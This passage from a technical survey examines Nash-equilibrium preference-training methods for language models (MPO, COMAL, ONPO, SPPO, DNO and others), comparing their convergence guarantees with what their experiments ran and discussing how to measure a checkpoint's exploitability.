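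| τ | Outer steps | Inner rounds to cut the error a thousandfold | Total rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 500 | 18 | about 9,000 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 702 | about 5,600 |
| 0.01 | 2 | about 69,000 | about 138,000 |

The theory requires more than a thousandfold cut. Liu and colleagues also prove convergence with inexact inner solutions, but the permitted error at outer step t shrinks as 1/t⁴ and depends exponentially on the smallest equilibrium probability. In the example, the first inner solution must be within a divergence of about 2 × 10^(−20) of the exact one, which takes about 4,300 rounds at τ = 0.1.

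### A frozen opponent in MPO's implementation

In MPO's theory, both players change in every inner round. The published algorithm for language models instead pits the current model against the reference policy, and keeps that opponent frozen until the next outer step. The inner loop then trains a reply to a fixed opponent. With exact updates it converges to

π_ref(y) exp( P(y ≻ π_ref) / τ ) / Z,

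which is one round of plain self-play with step size 1/τ. Stopping the inner loop early only makes the step smaller.

This brings back the problem that MPO was meant to solve. MPO's safety experiments use a penalty of 0.2, which corresponds to a step size of 5. On the A, B and C cycle, the algorithm with converged inner loops would produce the same 16 rounds as plain self-play at η = 5, after which some rival beats the last iterate 66% of the time. The match is less exact for a real language model, because MPO applies its rewards and penalties token by token, but the convergence theorem still doesn't describe this algorithm.

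COMAL's implementation doesn't have this flaw. It uses INPO as the inner loop, and INPO compares pairs of responses drawn from the current model.

### Predicting the next win rates

Optimistic multiplicative weights needs neither a penalty nor a second loop. Let g_t(y) again be the win rate of response y against the current policy. The method assumes that win rates will change next round by as much as they changed in the last one, and updates the policy on that forecast:

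π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( η (2g_t(y) − g_{t−1}(y)) ).

In the A, B and C game, C's win rate rises as A becomes more common. The forecast extrapolates this rise, so the policy shifts toward C earlier and its cycles shrink. Near the uniform mixture at η = 2, a plain update increases the distance from equilibrium by about 2.6% per round, while an optimistic update eventually reduces it by about 2.9% per round. The optimistic update evaluates the win rates once per round, half as often as Nash Mirror Prox.

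*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the last iterate converges linearly to an equilibrium of the original game after a burn-in period. The game may have many equilibria, but at least one must give every response positive probability. The step size must be below 1/(2L), where L is the largest amount by which one response's win rate against another exceeds one half.

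After the burn-in, the divergence shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to η²ε³C². Here ε is the smallest probability in the equilibrium closest to the starting policy, and C measures how far win rates must depart from one half when a policy is a given distance from equilibrium. An earlier analysis required a unique equilibrium and had a factor of exp(−3 log N/ε) in place of ε³, where N is the number of responses. In the A, B and C game, ε³ is 1/27, compared with 1/19,683 for the earlier factor.

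During the burn-in, a response that is part of the equilibrium may become extremely rare. Even if it wins nearly every match, it can take many rounds to reach a non-negligible probability, because its probability grows exponentially from an exponentially small value. The bound on the burn-in grows as N²/(C⁴ε⁶). With 50,000^100 responses, ε is at most 10^(−469), and if the starting divergence is 1, the bound exceeds 10^3,700 rounds. Chen and colleagues say that their bounds are probably not tight, but no plausible tightening would make them useful at this scale.

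Chen and colleagues also prove a lemma that if one equilibrium gives every response some probability, then every response wins exactly half the time against every equilibrium. This makes full support a strong condition, because a language model's responses made of random tokens would have to tie with the equilibrium policy.

### How slow the last iterate can be

A better proof could not eliminate the dependence on the game. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, a 2024 paper cited by Chen and colleagues, proves that the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights can converge arbitrarily slowly, even when each player has only two actions. This is consistent with the linear rate because ε and C can be arbitrarily close to zero.

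A preference game with only two responses can't be that hard, since one of them wins or they tie. But four responses are enough. Take any game with two actions per player in which the row player's payoff M lies between 0 and 1, and let a response be a pair (i, j) of a row and a column. Define the judge's preference as

P((i, j) ≻ (i′, j′)) = 1/2 + (M(i, j′) − M(i′, j))/2.

If training starts from the uniform policy, the row and column stay independent, and each follows the optimistic update of the original two-action game at half the step size. The combined policy's exploitability is half the duality gap of that game, so any delay in reducing the gap equally delays the reduction in exploitability.

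The title of the 2024 paper gives the cause, which is that the algorithm does not forget. Without a penalty, the log-probability of a response is a sum over all past win rates, and old win rates count as much as recent ones. In Nash-MD, a fixed penalty multiplies the weight on past win rates by 1 − ητ each round, which is one reason the regularized theorems have rates that hold for every game. The outer loop of COMAL, like optimistic multiplicative weights, adds up win rates without discounting.

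### The same update with a guarantee for the average

*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* applies this idea to language models as ONPO (optimistic Nash policy optimization). ONPO uses the previous round's win rates as the forecast, so its exact update is optimistic multiplicative weights. The February 2025 preprint proves a bound on the duality gap of the averaged policy that shrinks as 1/T, faster than the 1/√T of plain self-play. The bound doesn't require the equilibrium to be unique or have full support, and it holds without a burn-in period. But the algorithm returns the last policy, which the bound doesn't cover.

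The theorem states the bound as 4√D/T, where D is the largest divergence of any policy from the starting policy. This can't be right when D is large. Suppose there are two responses, and the better one always beats the other but starts with a probability of e^(−100), so that D is about 100. At the theorem's step size of 1/2, the odds of the better response grow by a factor of e^(1/4) per round, so it stays rare for most of the first 400 rounds. A rival policy that always gives the better response then beats the averaged policy nearly every time. The gap at T = 400 is therefore almost 1, while the bound is 0.1.

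The standard analysis of optimistic updates gives about 4D/T, which matches the example. With this correction, holding every rival to a 55% win rate takes about 43,000 rounds from a uniform start over 100-token responses, compared with 216,000 for plain self-play. The published abstract gives a linear rate for the last iterate, but the preprint's theorems don't include it. Given the slow examples above, any linear rate for this update must depend on the game.

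### Making the average the last iterate

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, the 2025 paper that proves the regret identity used earlier, also describes A2L, a reduction that converts a learning algorithm whose average iterate converges into another whose last iterate is that average.

Suppose the base algorithm has produced π_1, …, π_t. The player doesn't play π_t. It plays their average π̄_t and observes the win rate of each response against that average. Because win rates are linear in the opponent's policy, the player can recover the win rates against π_t alone:

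P(y ≻ π_t) = t P(y ≻ π̄_t) − (t − 1) P(y ≻ π̄_{t−1}).

It passes these to the base algorithm, which computes π_{t+1} as if everyone had been playing the base policies. If the base algorithm is optimistic multiplicative weights, started from a uniform policy, the last iterate inherits a bound proportional to (log N)/T. The bound doesn't require a full-support equilibrium or a burn-in period, and its constants depend on the game only through its size.

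The proof assumes that payoffs are linear in each player's policy, so it doesn't cover games with a KL penalty. It also requires the player to represent an exact average in every round. A network of fixed size generally can't do this, so a developer would have to store the checkpoints or distil the mixture again after every round.

Noise is another obstacle, because the recovery formula at round t multiplies measurement errors by about 1.4t. At round 1,000, estimating one response's win rate with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 50 million comparisons against each of the two averages.

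A developer can avoid this noise by measuring win rates against π_t directly, because the developer controls both players. A2L is useful for independent players who see only the results of the policies they play. For training a language model, it reduces to running ordinary self-play and returning the averaged policy.

### Accepting a small error instead

A developer who needs only a fixed accuracy can also keep one reference policy and make the penalty very weak. Against any rival, the regularized equilibrium's win rate falls below 50% by at most τ times the rival's divergence from the reference. With a uniform reference over 100-token responses, τ = 0.000023 keeps this shortfall within 0.025. By the bound for Nash Mirror Prox, training error adds at most another 0.025 after about 361,000 exact rounds, so no rival beats the last iterate more than 55% of the time.

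This guarantee holds for every preference model and does not require a full-support equilibrium. Chen and colleagues list a result of this type for EGPO, in which the number of rounds needed to reach a duality gap of δ grows roughly as 1/δ. That is far more rounds than any training run uses, but the result does give a definite number, unlike the limits proved for MPO and COMAL.

### Tests in small games

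Liu and colleagues compared algorithms using exact updates on three responses a, b and c, where b beats a and c beats b, each with probability 0.9, and a beats c with probability 0.8. The original game's only equilibrium gives a, b and c with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. Iterative IPO and SPPO, which behave like plain self-play, cycled around it. Iterative DPO jumped between policies that each almost always give a single response, and INPO converged to the equilibrium of the regularized game. COMAL reached the original game's equilibrium, using 200 outer steps of 25 inner rounds each.

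Chen and colleagues tested optimistic multiplicative weights on random games, using exact updates in games with ten responses and a small neural network in games with 100. With exact updates, the duality gap fell linearly in every game. With the network, the method also did better than the others, though its gap was noisy. SPPO, MPO and ONPO solve an optimization problem in each round. With ten gradient steps for each of these problems, they failed to converge and took 3 to 10 times as long to run.

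ONPO and the winning method have the same update when it is computed exactly, so ONPO's failure must come from how it approximates that update. The games also favour the theorem, because in all but one setting they are built to have an equilibrium that gives every response positive probability. Chen and colleagues did not test a language model because they lacked the resources.

### COMAL on a language model

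Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, for up to 42 iterations, or seven passes over the prompts. An 8-billion-parameter preference model chose the training pairs and judged the final comparisons. COMAL trained the same way as INPO for the first 12 iterations, then replaced the reference policy with the current model. The table shows COMAL's win rates.

| Opponent | Best checkpoints | Last checkpoints |
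|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Iterative IPO | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| INPO, stronger penalty | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| INPO, weaker penalty | 51.3% | 56.8% |

The test set has 805 prompts, so the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. COMAL's lead over INPO with the weaker penalty could be chance when their best checkpoints are compared. The lead is clear at the last checkpoints because that version of INPO got worse late in training. A developer who selects checkpoints on validation data would therefore gain little from using COMAL instead of that version of INPO.

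COMAL's stability may have another cause. When Liu and colleagues moved the reference policy, they also raised the penalty on each update, 1/η, from 0.002 to 0.01. Separating the two effects would require a run that raises the penalty but keeps the old reference. COMAL's run also falls outside the conditions of the inner convergence theorem, because with η = 500 and ητ = 1/3, its step size is about 375,000 times the largest the theorem permits.

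### MPO's safety runs

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, another small open model, to give safer answers in three rounds of self-play, updating the opponent and reference policy after each round. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's. The last column counts a tie as half a win, as in the definition of win rate used here.

| Model | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate |
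|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 51.8% | 21.7% | 26.5% | 65.1% |
| Round 2 | 69.9% | 10.8% | 19.3% | 79.6% |
| Round 3 | 79.5% | 9.6% | 10.9% | 85.0% |
| Without self-play | 30.1% | 15.7% | 54.2% | 57.2% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 questions, so each win rate is uncertain by up to about ten points. Harm scores from a separate model show the same trend. On one set of prompts, the average fell from 6.37 for the starting model to −3.76, −8.96 and −11.38 over the three rounds. The run without self-play used as many prompts as all three rounds together but reached only −4.18, about the same as after the first round.

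Wang and colleagues conclude that a model trained against a fixed opponent overfits to that opponent. Their model also did clearly worse in an ablation that kept the reference policy fixed. They take this as confirmation that a fixed reference leads only to the regularized equilibrium.

A weaker constraint is a simpler explanation for the ablation's result than a better equilibrium. With exact updates at a penalty of 0.2, one round can change the relative probability of two responses by a factor of at most e^5, but three rounds with a moving reference can change it by up to e^15. A fixed reference with a third of the penalty would allow the same change. Without that control, the ablation can't separate the two explanations.

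Implementation also had a large effect. Subtracting the penalty from the reward is equivalent in theory to adding it to the loss, but the variant that did this reached a harm score of only −4.81 after three rounds, although Wang and colleagues also used a smaller penalty coefficient for it.

### Why these gains don't measure distance to equilibrium

A win rate against one fixed opponent is weak evidence of how exploitable a policy is (see the first section), and the starting model is usually easy to beat. When preferences form a cycle, the reported win rate would even fall if training moved the policy away from the best reply to the starting model and towards the equilibrium.

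The model that wins more often against the starting model needn't win head to head, and COMAL's results contain a mild example. The best INPO checkpoint with the stronger penalty beat the starting model 77.0% of the time, more often than COMAL did, but lost to COMAL 55.2% of the time. The difference between their win rates against the starting model is small enough to be noise.

Safety is also a poor test of a method designed for cyclic preferences. Wang and colleagues chose it because it is a single, well-defined dimension. If the judge prefers whichever answer is safer, its preferences contain no cycle, and a reward model can represent them. Falling harm scores then show that the optimizer works, but not whether its last iterate converges when preferences are cyclic.

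A direct test would be to freeze the final model and train rivals to beat it. The best rival's win rate minus one half would be a lower bound on exploitability. Neither team reports such a test for its language models.

### What each theorem covers

In the table, N is the number of outer steps, T the number of rounds and δ the target duality gap.

| Method | Object covered | Game | Rate | Main assumptions |
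|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO, inner loop | last iterate | regularized | linear | small step size, exact updates |
| MPO, outer loop | last regularized equilibrium | original | limit only | exact inner solutions; proof has a gap without full support |
| MPO with squared distance instead of KL | last iterate | original | 1/√N | increasingly accurate inner solutions; constants depend on the game |
| COMAL | last iterate | original | limit only | full-support equilibrium; exact or increasingly accurate inner solutions |
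| Optimistic multiplicative weights | last iterate | original | linear after a burn-in | full-support equilibrium; constants depend on the game |
| ONPO, February 2025 preprint | averaged policy | original | 1/T | exact updates, step size at most 1/2 |
| A2L with optimistic multiplicative weights | last iterate, equal to the average of the base run | original | 1/T | exact win rates; policies that can represent averages |
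| Nash Mirror Prox with a very weak penalty | last iterate | original, up to a chosen error | about 1/δ rounds | exact updates; rivals at a bounded divergence from the reference |

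## What published training runs return and test

SPO, SPPO and DNO each have a theorem about the averaged policy of an exact algorithm. The experiments that made these methods known neither ran the exact algorithm nor reported the averaged policy. SPPO and DNO trained language models for three to six rounds, with approximate updates, and reported a single checkpoint.

| | SPO | SPPO | DNO |
|---|---|---|---|
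| Policy in the theorem | average of all rounds | average of all rounds | average of all rounds |
| Update in the theorem | exact win rates against the current policy | exact win rates against the current policy | exact win rates against the current policy |
| Update in the experiments | reinforcement learning on win rates against recent samples | squared-error fit to two of five samples per prompt | DPO loss on pairs with clearly different ratings |
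| Rounds | one per sampled run of the task, over millions of steps | 3 | 3, or 6 in a larger experiment |
| Result reported | average choice over training, or performance during training | round 3 | round 3, or round 6 |

### SPO: recent samples as the opponent

In the practical version of SPO, Swamy and colleagues keep a queue of the most recent runs of the task, typically 10 to 100, and reward each new run by its win rate against the queue. They divide this reward evenly over the run's steps and pass it to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The opponent is therefore a short moving average of recent policies, whereas the theorem uses only the current policy as the opponent.

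A queue of old responses doesn't work for language models, because those responses answer other prompts. Swamy and colleagues instead propose sampling at least two responses to each prompt and comparing them with each other, but they leave experiments on this version to later work.

The practical algorithm returns the policy from the round that does best on validation data. This rule is clear when the task has a score, as most of the simulated control tasks do. When preferences form a cycle, which round is best depends on the opponent used for comparison. In the ant experiment, whatever direction the chosen checkpoint favours, some other direction beats it. The reported results are learning curves and averages over training, so they don't show how exploitable a selected checkpoint would be.

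### SPPO: a constant and five samples

The exact SPPO update sets the log of each response's probability ratio to η times its win rate, minus log Z_t. Estimating Z_t takes extra samples and judge calls, so Wu and colleagues replace log Z_t with the constant η/2. They justify the constant by assuming that every match is equally likely to be a certain win or a certain loss, so each response's win rate tends to one half as the number of samples grows. But if every response wins half the time, the update leaves the policy unchanged. Otherwise, log Z_t is larger than η/2, so the constant makes the targets too high.

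The difference is very large at the η of 1,000 used in the experiments. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often and the judge prefers one of them 70% of the time. Their win rates against the policy are 0.6 and 0.4. The exact update almost doubles the probability of the preferred response, a log-ratio of 0.69. With the constant, the target log-ratio is 100, which would multiply a probability of one half by e^100. No policy can reach this target, so the training settings must determine how far the model moves. Wu and colleagues used a very small learning rate and started each new round from the model they had after one pass over about 20,000 prompts.

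The win rates are also rough estimates. For each prompt, Wu and colleagues sample five responses and score each one against all five with PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. Each response is also compared with itself, so one that always beats the other four gets an estimated win rate of 0.9. An error of 0.01 in the estimate moves the target log-ratio by 10, which changes the probability ratio by a factor of about 22,000. Training then uses only the responses with the highest and lowest scores, although the theorem's loss averages over everything the policy would write.

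The method still raised benchmark scores. After three rounds, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 28.3% when the training win rates were estimated from two responses, compared with 28.5% when they were estimated from five. On this benchmark, a judge model compares the trained model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4-Turbo's. The length-controlled rate uses a regression to remove the advantage of longer answers. The result suggests that the choice of winner and loser affects the score more than the exact win rates that the theorem needs.

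Wu and colleagues report every round but present the third as their result. They chose training settings by average PairRM win rate on held-out prompts. When *RSPO* repeated SPPO for up to nine rounds, the third was again the best. *RSPO* hypothesizes that later rounds scored lower because they over-optimized an imperfect preference model.

### DNO: ratings, a margin and the DPO loss

In DNO's practical version, Rosset and colleagues sample five responses to each prompt from the current model and add a "gold" response from GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo then rates all six side by side on a six-point scale. In each training pair, the preferred response must be rated at least five, and the other must be rated at least two points lower, or one point lower if the preferred response came from the model in training. They train the next model on these pairs with the DPO loss. Each round also reuses up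 to 30% of the previous round's pairs, 15% of those from the round before that, and so on.

Ratings bring back the single scores that the preference game was meant to avoid. If the judge rates A, B and C in a single query, the pairs built from those ratings follow their order and can't form a cycle. A response's rating may still depend on what else is in the query. The average rating of the fixed GPT-4-Turbo responses fell from 4.99 to 4.59 over three rounds while the model's own responses improved, although each round also used different prompts.

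The reused pairs keep their old ratings. But in the exact update, a response's reward is its win rate against the current policy, so which of two responses has the higher reward can change between rounds. In the cycle of A, B and C, for example, A has a higher win rate than B against a policy that mostly answers B, but a lower one against a policy that mostly answers C. Old pairs are safe to reuse only if such reversals are rare.

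Rosset and colleagues ran three rounds on about 60,000 prompts and reported the third. They also ran six rounds on about ten times as many prompts. The next table gives the six-round results. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions on which GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10.

| Round | Win rate against GPT-4-Turbo | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.0% | 10.8% | 6.88 |
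| 1 | 10.7% | 9.0% | 6.53 |
| 2 | 16.9% | 14.6% | 7.42 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 21.8% | 7.21 |
| 4 | 29.1% | 22.9% | 7.24 |
| 5 | 35.0% | 32.1% | 6.75 |
| 6 | 34.4% | 33.1% | 6.97 |

The algorithm returns the round that scores best on validation data, but which round is best depends on the measure. It is round 5 by plain win rate, round 6 by length-controlled win rate and round 2 by MT-Bench. Rosset and colleagues' headline figure of 33% is the length-controlled win rate for round 6. Their headline gain of 26 points appears to compare that figure with the starting model's plain win rate. When both models are scored on the same measure, the gain is 22.3 points with length control and 27.4 without.

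### The reported round is not in the mixture

Even with exact updates, the theorems for SPPO and DNO wouldn't cover the reported policy. Both papers number the starting model π_1, so three rounds of training produce π_2, π_3 and π_4. With T = 3, the averaged policy mixes π_1, π_2 and π_3 but leaves out π_4, the model that the papers report as round 3. Including π_4 would require the bound for T = 4, which is just as vacuous for language models.

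The mixture would also score lower on a benchmark. Its plain win rate against a fixed opponent is the average of its members' win rates. For SPPO on Mistral-7B, the members scored 14.7%, 23.5% and 27.6% against GPT-4-Turbo, so the mixture would score about 22%, compared with 31% for round 3. A developer who judges by this score has no reason to deploy the mixture, even though it is the policy that has the guarantee.

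### An independent run of DNO

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the practical version of DNO from its published description and tested it on two other models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. The study was published in November 2026, but the experiments date from the second half of 2024. They used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4-Turbo for gold responses and ratings. They trained each model for three rounds, using a different third of 63,967 prompts in each round and making one pass over that round's pairs.

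Every round was evaluated on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions against GPT-4o and the older GPT-4-0613. GPT-4o judged both comparisons, and the trained models answered at a temperature close to zero, unlike in training.

| Model | Against GPT-4o, length-controlled (plain) | Against GPT-4-0613, length-controlled (plain) | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, start | 31.7% (35.5%) | 49.6% (62.2%) | 2,237 |
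| Llama, round 1 | 39.0% (43.0%) | 61.4% (68.5%) | 3,281 |
| Llama, round 2 | 41.6% (44.7%) | 64.9% (71.4%) | 3,626 |
| Llama, round 3 | 45.3% (48.3%) | 70.2% (74.6%) | 3,786 |
| Mistral, start | 6.8% (5.5%) | 18.4% (18.7%) | 1,375 |
| Mistral, round 1 | 9.9% (10.6%) | 33.6% (35.1%) | 2,424 |
| Mistral, round 2 | 13.6% (13.5%) | 38.7% (40.2%) | 5,365 |
| Mistral, round 3 | 18.4% (18.5%) | 38.2% (37.9%) | 7,506 |

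Llama improved in every round against both opponents. Mistral kept improving against GPT-4o but did worse against GPT-4-0613 after round 2. Its plain win rate fell by 2.3 points, but each plain rate has a standard error of up to 1.9 points, so the drop may be noise. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they can't tell a real decline from chance. They also suggest, but did not test, that GPT-4o's gold responses may pull the model towards GPT-4o's style, which the judge may score differently depending on the opponent.

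These gains are harder to interpret because the answers also grew longer, to about 1.7 times their earlier length for Llama and about 5.5 times for Mistral. About 5% of Llama's final answers reached or nearly reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. The ratings did not control for length, and nobody has validated the benchmark's length correction for answers as long as Mistral's. Rosset and colleagues had also seen lengths at least double after the first round, and described this as computation wasted on a spurious signal.

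A bigger problem is that GPT-4o wrote the gold responses, rated the candidates, served as one of the opponents and judged the results. In each round, 23% to 67% of the new training pairs had a GPT-4o response as the preferred one. Tsai and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues showing that a judge favours models trained on its output, and accept that part of the measured gain may be similarity to GPT-4o. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the candidates instead, the 8B model kept 62% of its length-controlled gain against GPT-4o. When Mistral Large did, the Mistral model kept 82%. This is only a partial check, because GPT-4o was still the judge and Tsai and colleagues had not recorded which model wrote the gold responses in these runs.

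Tsai and colleagues also removed parts of the method in separate runs on Llama. Without the gold responses, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o fell from 43.9% to 37.0%. Without the reused pairs, the win rate was 9.9 points lower than in a matched run. Varying the number of samples per prompt between one and seven changed the win rate by at most 2.1 points, with no trend, and varying the minimum rating gap between one and five points changed it by at most 2.4 points.

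These differences are uncertain because two implementations of the same recipe differed by about as much as removing a major component did. The runs that varied the rating gap used separate training scripts, and the one with the standard gap of two points reached only 37.7%, more than six points below the full method in the other ablation runs. Still, the parts that seemed to matter most, a stronger model's answers and a memory of old pairs, do not distinguish the Nash update from ordinary preference training.

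### Where DNO leaves its theory

Rosset and colleagues suggest that a carefully designed iterative DPO algorithm could approach the Nash equilibrium of any preference model. Tsai and colleagues say that the guarantees do not cover the practical procedure, and explain why in a section on approximation error.

The loss is one reason. The target in DNO's theoretical loss is the logistic function of the difference between two responses' win rates, which is at most about 0.73 because win rates lie between 0 and 1. The DPO loss sets the target to 1 for every pair. Rosset and colleagues justify this by multiplying the win rates and the penalty coefficient by the same constant, which leaves the exact update unchanged and pushes the targets towards 1. For a pair whose win rates differ by 0.5, a target of 0.99 requires a constant of about 9.2. With the DPO coefficient of 0.1 that Tsai and colleagues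 used, the multiplicative-weights step size η is then about 92. This makes the η/8 term in the bound for the averaged policy 11.5, far more than any possible exploitability.

Keeping only pairs with a large rating gap is supposed to make a smaller constant sufficient, but the difference in win rate that corresponds to a two-point gap is unknown, and Tsai and colleagues did not measure it. The DPO loss on a consistently labelled pair also keeps falling as the model separates the two responses further, without ever reaching a minimum, so the size of each round's step depends on when training stops.

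Noisy ratings are another source of error. GPT-4o sometimes returned too few scores or numbered them inconsistently, and the pipeline discarded those replies. The gold response always came last in the query, so any position bias affected its score consistently. The five sampled responses also cover little of what a model might write. The pipeline draws them only at the start of each round, so they represent the current model less well as training proceeds.

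The list explains why a theorem about exact updates doesn't cover the result, but whether the result is exploitable has to be measured. Tsai and colleagues did not test cyclic preferences or evaluate the mixture of rounds. Their table does let us calculate that an equal mixture of Llama's starting model and first two rounds would win about 41% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 48% for round 3. These win rates don't measure how either policy would do against its own strongest opponent.

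### What a fixed opponent can show

Exploitability depends on the best of all rivals, and a benchmark supplies one of them. For an opponent q,

exploitability of π ≥ 1/2 − P(π ≻ q).

A win rate below one half gives a positive lower bound on exploitability, but a win rate above one half gives only a negative bound, which is uninformative because exploitability is never negative. The bound requires plain win rates because a length-controlled rate is an adjusted score, not the probability of winning a match in the game.

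| Model | Opponent | Plain win rate | Exploitability at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Mistral, round 3 | GPT-4-Turbo | 31.0% | 0.19 |
| SPPO, Llama 3, round 3 | GPT-4-Turbo | 39.9% | 0.10 |
| DNO, six-round run, round 6 | GPT-4-Turbo | 34.4% | 0.16 |
| DNO by Tsai and colleagues, Llama, round 3 | GPT-4o | 48.3% | 0.02, within the margin of error |
| DNO by Tsai and colleagues, Llama, round 3 | GPT-4-0613 | 74.6% | 0 |

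A rival's win contradicts the guarantee only if the rival comes from the permitted class and wins under the preferences that defined the game. The first three models are clearly not equilibria if GPT-4-Turbo counts as a permitted rival and the benchmark's judge defines the preferences, but this isn't a fair objection to the training methods. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters may be unable to produce GPT-4-Turbo's answers, which would put GPT-4-Turbo outside the permitted class. The preferences also differ, since SPPO trained on PairRM's preferences and DNO on ratings, while AlpacaEval asks a model which of two answers is better.

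The last two rows are for the same checkpoint. It seems dominant against GPT-4-0613, but against GPT-4o it has 388 wins, 416 losses and one tie, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even record. Neither result puts a limit on how often an untested model could beat it.

Which of two models ranks higher can also depend on the opponent. In the experiments by Tsai and colleagues, DPO trained once on a fixed dataset had a lower length-controlled win rate than DNO's second round against GPT-4o (37.0% vs. 41.6%) but a higher one against GPT-4-0613 (66.4% vs. 64.9%). The trained Llama 8B model scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B against both opponents, but the two were not compared directly.

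### Choosing a checkpoint by its score

If the validation data consist of matches against one opponent, choosing the best round optimizes against that opponent. Suppose a developer tests rounds 1, 6, 11 and 16 from the earlier 16-round example of self-play on the cycle of A, B and C against a benchmark that always answers B. Their win rates are about 56%, 40%, 50% and 67%, so the developer picks round 16. That round answers A 88% of the time and has the highest exploitability of the four, 0.16, compared with 0.04 for round 1.

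Picking the best round also inflates the reported score. Suppose nine rounds were equally good and each plain win rate had an independent standard error of 1.6 points, as it would for a win rate of about 30% on 805 prompts. The best of the nine would then score about 2.4 points above its true win rate on average. The effect is smaller when rounds share prompts, because their errors are correlated. *RSPO* reports the best of nine SPPO rounds. This selection favours SPPO, the baseline, so it doesn't explain RSPO's advantage.

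The same problem applies to training settings. Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates and kept the better one after the first round or epoch, when the two differed by 5 to 10 points against GPT-4-0613. They acknowledge that the final results are optimistic if the rate was chosen on the reported benchmark. SPPO selects settings with PairRM on held-out prompts, which keeps the benchmark separate and uses the same judge that defines the game. But a policy with a high average win rate over a few opponents can still lose heavily to another.

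A better rule would choose the round with the highest worst-case win rate against a varied set of rivals. The final estimate would then come from a separate set of prompts. The rule follows the max-min definition of the equilibrium, though its result is only as good as the set of rivals.

### Testing a frozen checkpoint

Once a developer freezes a checkpoint π, finding its best rival is no longer a game. Each response y has a fixed reward, P(y ≻ π), so ordinary reinforcement learning can train the rival:

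1. Start the rival from the checkpoint or from another model in the permitted class.
2. For each prompt, sample a response from the rival and one or more from the frozen checkpoint, and reward the rival according to the judge's preference.
3. After training, compare fresh responses from both models on prompts that neither training nor selection used.

Measuring the rival's win rate to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 comparisons on different prompts. A 60% win rate shows that the checkpoint is exploitable, but a 50% win rate could mean that the checkpoint is good or that the search was poor. Running the same search against a checkpoint with a known weakness would help distinguish the two. It would also help to repeat the search from several starting points and without a strong KL penalty, because a penalty can keep the rival away from the responses that would win.

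A rival can be built with less compute and no training. It samples 16 responses from the checkpoint and uses the judge to pick the best. The judge then compares that response with a fresh one from the checkpoint. If the judge ranks responses strictly and without noise, the rival wins 94% of the time, because the fresh response is the best of all 17 only once in 17 cases. A checkpoint can resist this rival only if the judge is nearly indifferent among its typical answers, if the judge's preferences among them form cycles, or if the answers hardly vary.

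Wu and colleagues already built such a rival by using PairRM to pick the best of 16 responses from the third SPPO round, which raised the plain win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 31.0% to 34.9%. They don't report this best-of-16 policy's win rate against the ordinary round-3 policy under PairRM, which would have bounded exploitability in the game SPPO is meant to solve.

A rival can win by exploiting the judge. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which a model that gave the same specially written reply to every prompt reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Such a model counts as a rival under the definition of exploitability, but its wins come from a defect in the judge, so someone should read the winning responses before concluding that the checkpoint gives bad answers.

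#### Matches between rounds

Comparing all the saved rounds with each other is simpler than training a new rival. Including the starting model, three rounds require six matches and nine rounds require 45. A later round that loses to an earlier one reveals a cycle that comparing each round only with the previous one would miss. In the 16-round example, the match between rounds 6 and 16 gives a lower bound of 0.08 on the final policy's exploitability, half the true value. The same results give the averaged policy's win rate against every saved round.

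Wu and colleagues made this kind of comparison for three rounds each of SPPO, iterative DPO and iterative IPO, with PairRM as the judge. Within each method, newer rounds beat older ones, so they found no cycle between rounds. But each new SPPO round is trained against the previous one, so its win also shows that the previous round was exploitable. They present the third round as the result, but trained no later round that could test it in this way.

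Wu and colleagues also compared SPPO with other methods' models, and they say that IPO did better in the final round under PairRM. If the IPO model beat the reported SPPO checkpoint in a direct match, that checkpoint is not an equilibrium even among the models tested. Wu and colleagues attribute IPO's success to PairRM's bias towards long answers and point to SPPO's higher scores under GPT-4. On AlpacaEval, for example, SPPO's third-round model has a length-controlled win rate of 28.5%, compared with 20.1% for IPO's. This is a good reason to prefer the SPPO model, but the theorem applies to preferences under the training judge, PairRM, and not to those under GPT-4.

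None of the papers on SPO, SPPO, DNO or the DNO re-implementation reports training a new rival against the final frozen checkpoint. Tsai and colleagues' three rounds took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs, including generation and rating, so one extra round with the final model as a fixed opponent would take roughly half a day. A rival trained for one short DNO round would be weak, but if it won clearly, that would show that the final model is exploitable.

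### Use in released models

The released models described in these papers are research checkpoints. *RSPO* evaluates a published copy of the model from SPPO's third round, and Wu and colleagues evaluate a public Mistral model that the company Snorkel trained with three rounds of iterative DPO. Tsai and colleagues found no public implementation of DNO's practical version. None of the papers names a commercial assistant trained with SPO, SPPO or DNO.

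A method's name is a poor guide to what a developer runs. Wu and colleagues describe practical DNO as essentially the same as iterative DPO, and Tsai and colleagues say the two differ in how DNO constructs its pairs. A developer who repeatedly samples responses, ranks them and applies the DPO loss may therefore be running nearly the same procedure as practical DNO without mentioning a Nash equilibrium.

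## One response per prompt: sampling, temperature and preference cycles

Even a model that has reached the exact equilibrium gives a user one response at a time. In the cycle of A, B and C, no rival policy beats the uniform mixture on average. But the user receives only one of the three, and whichever it is, the judge prefers one particular alternative to it 70% of the time.

### Before and after the draw

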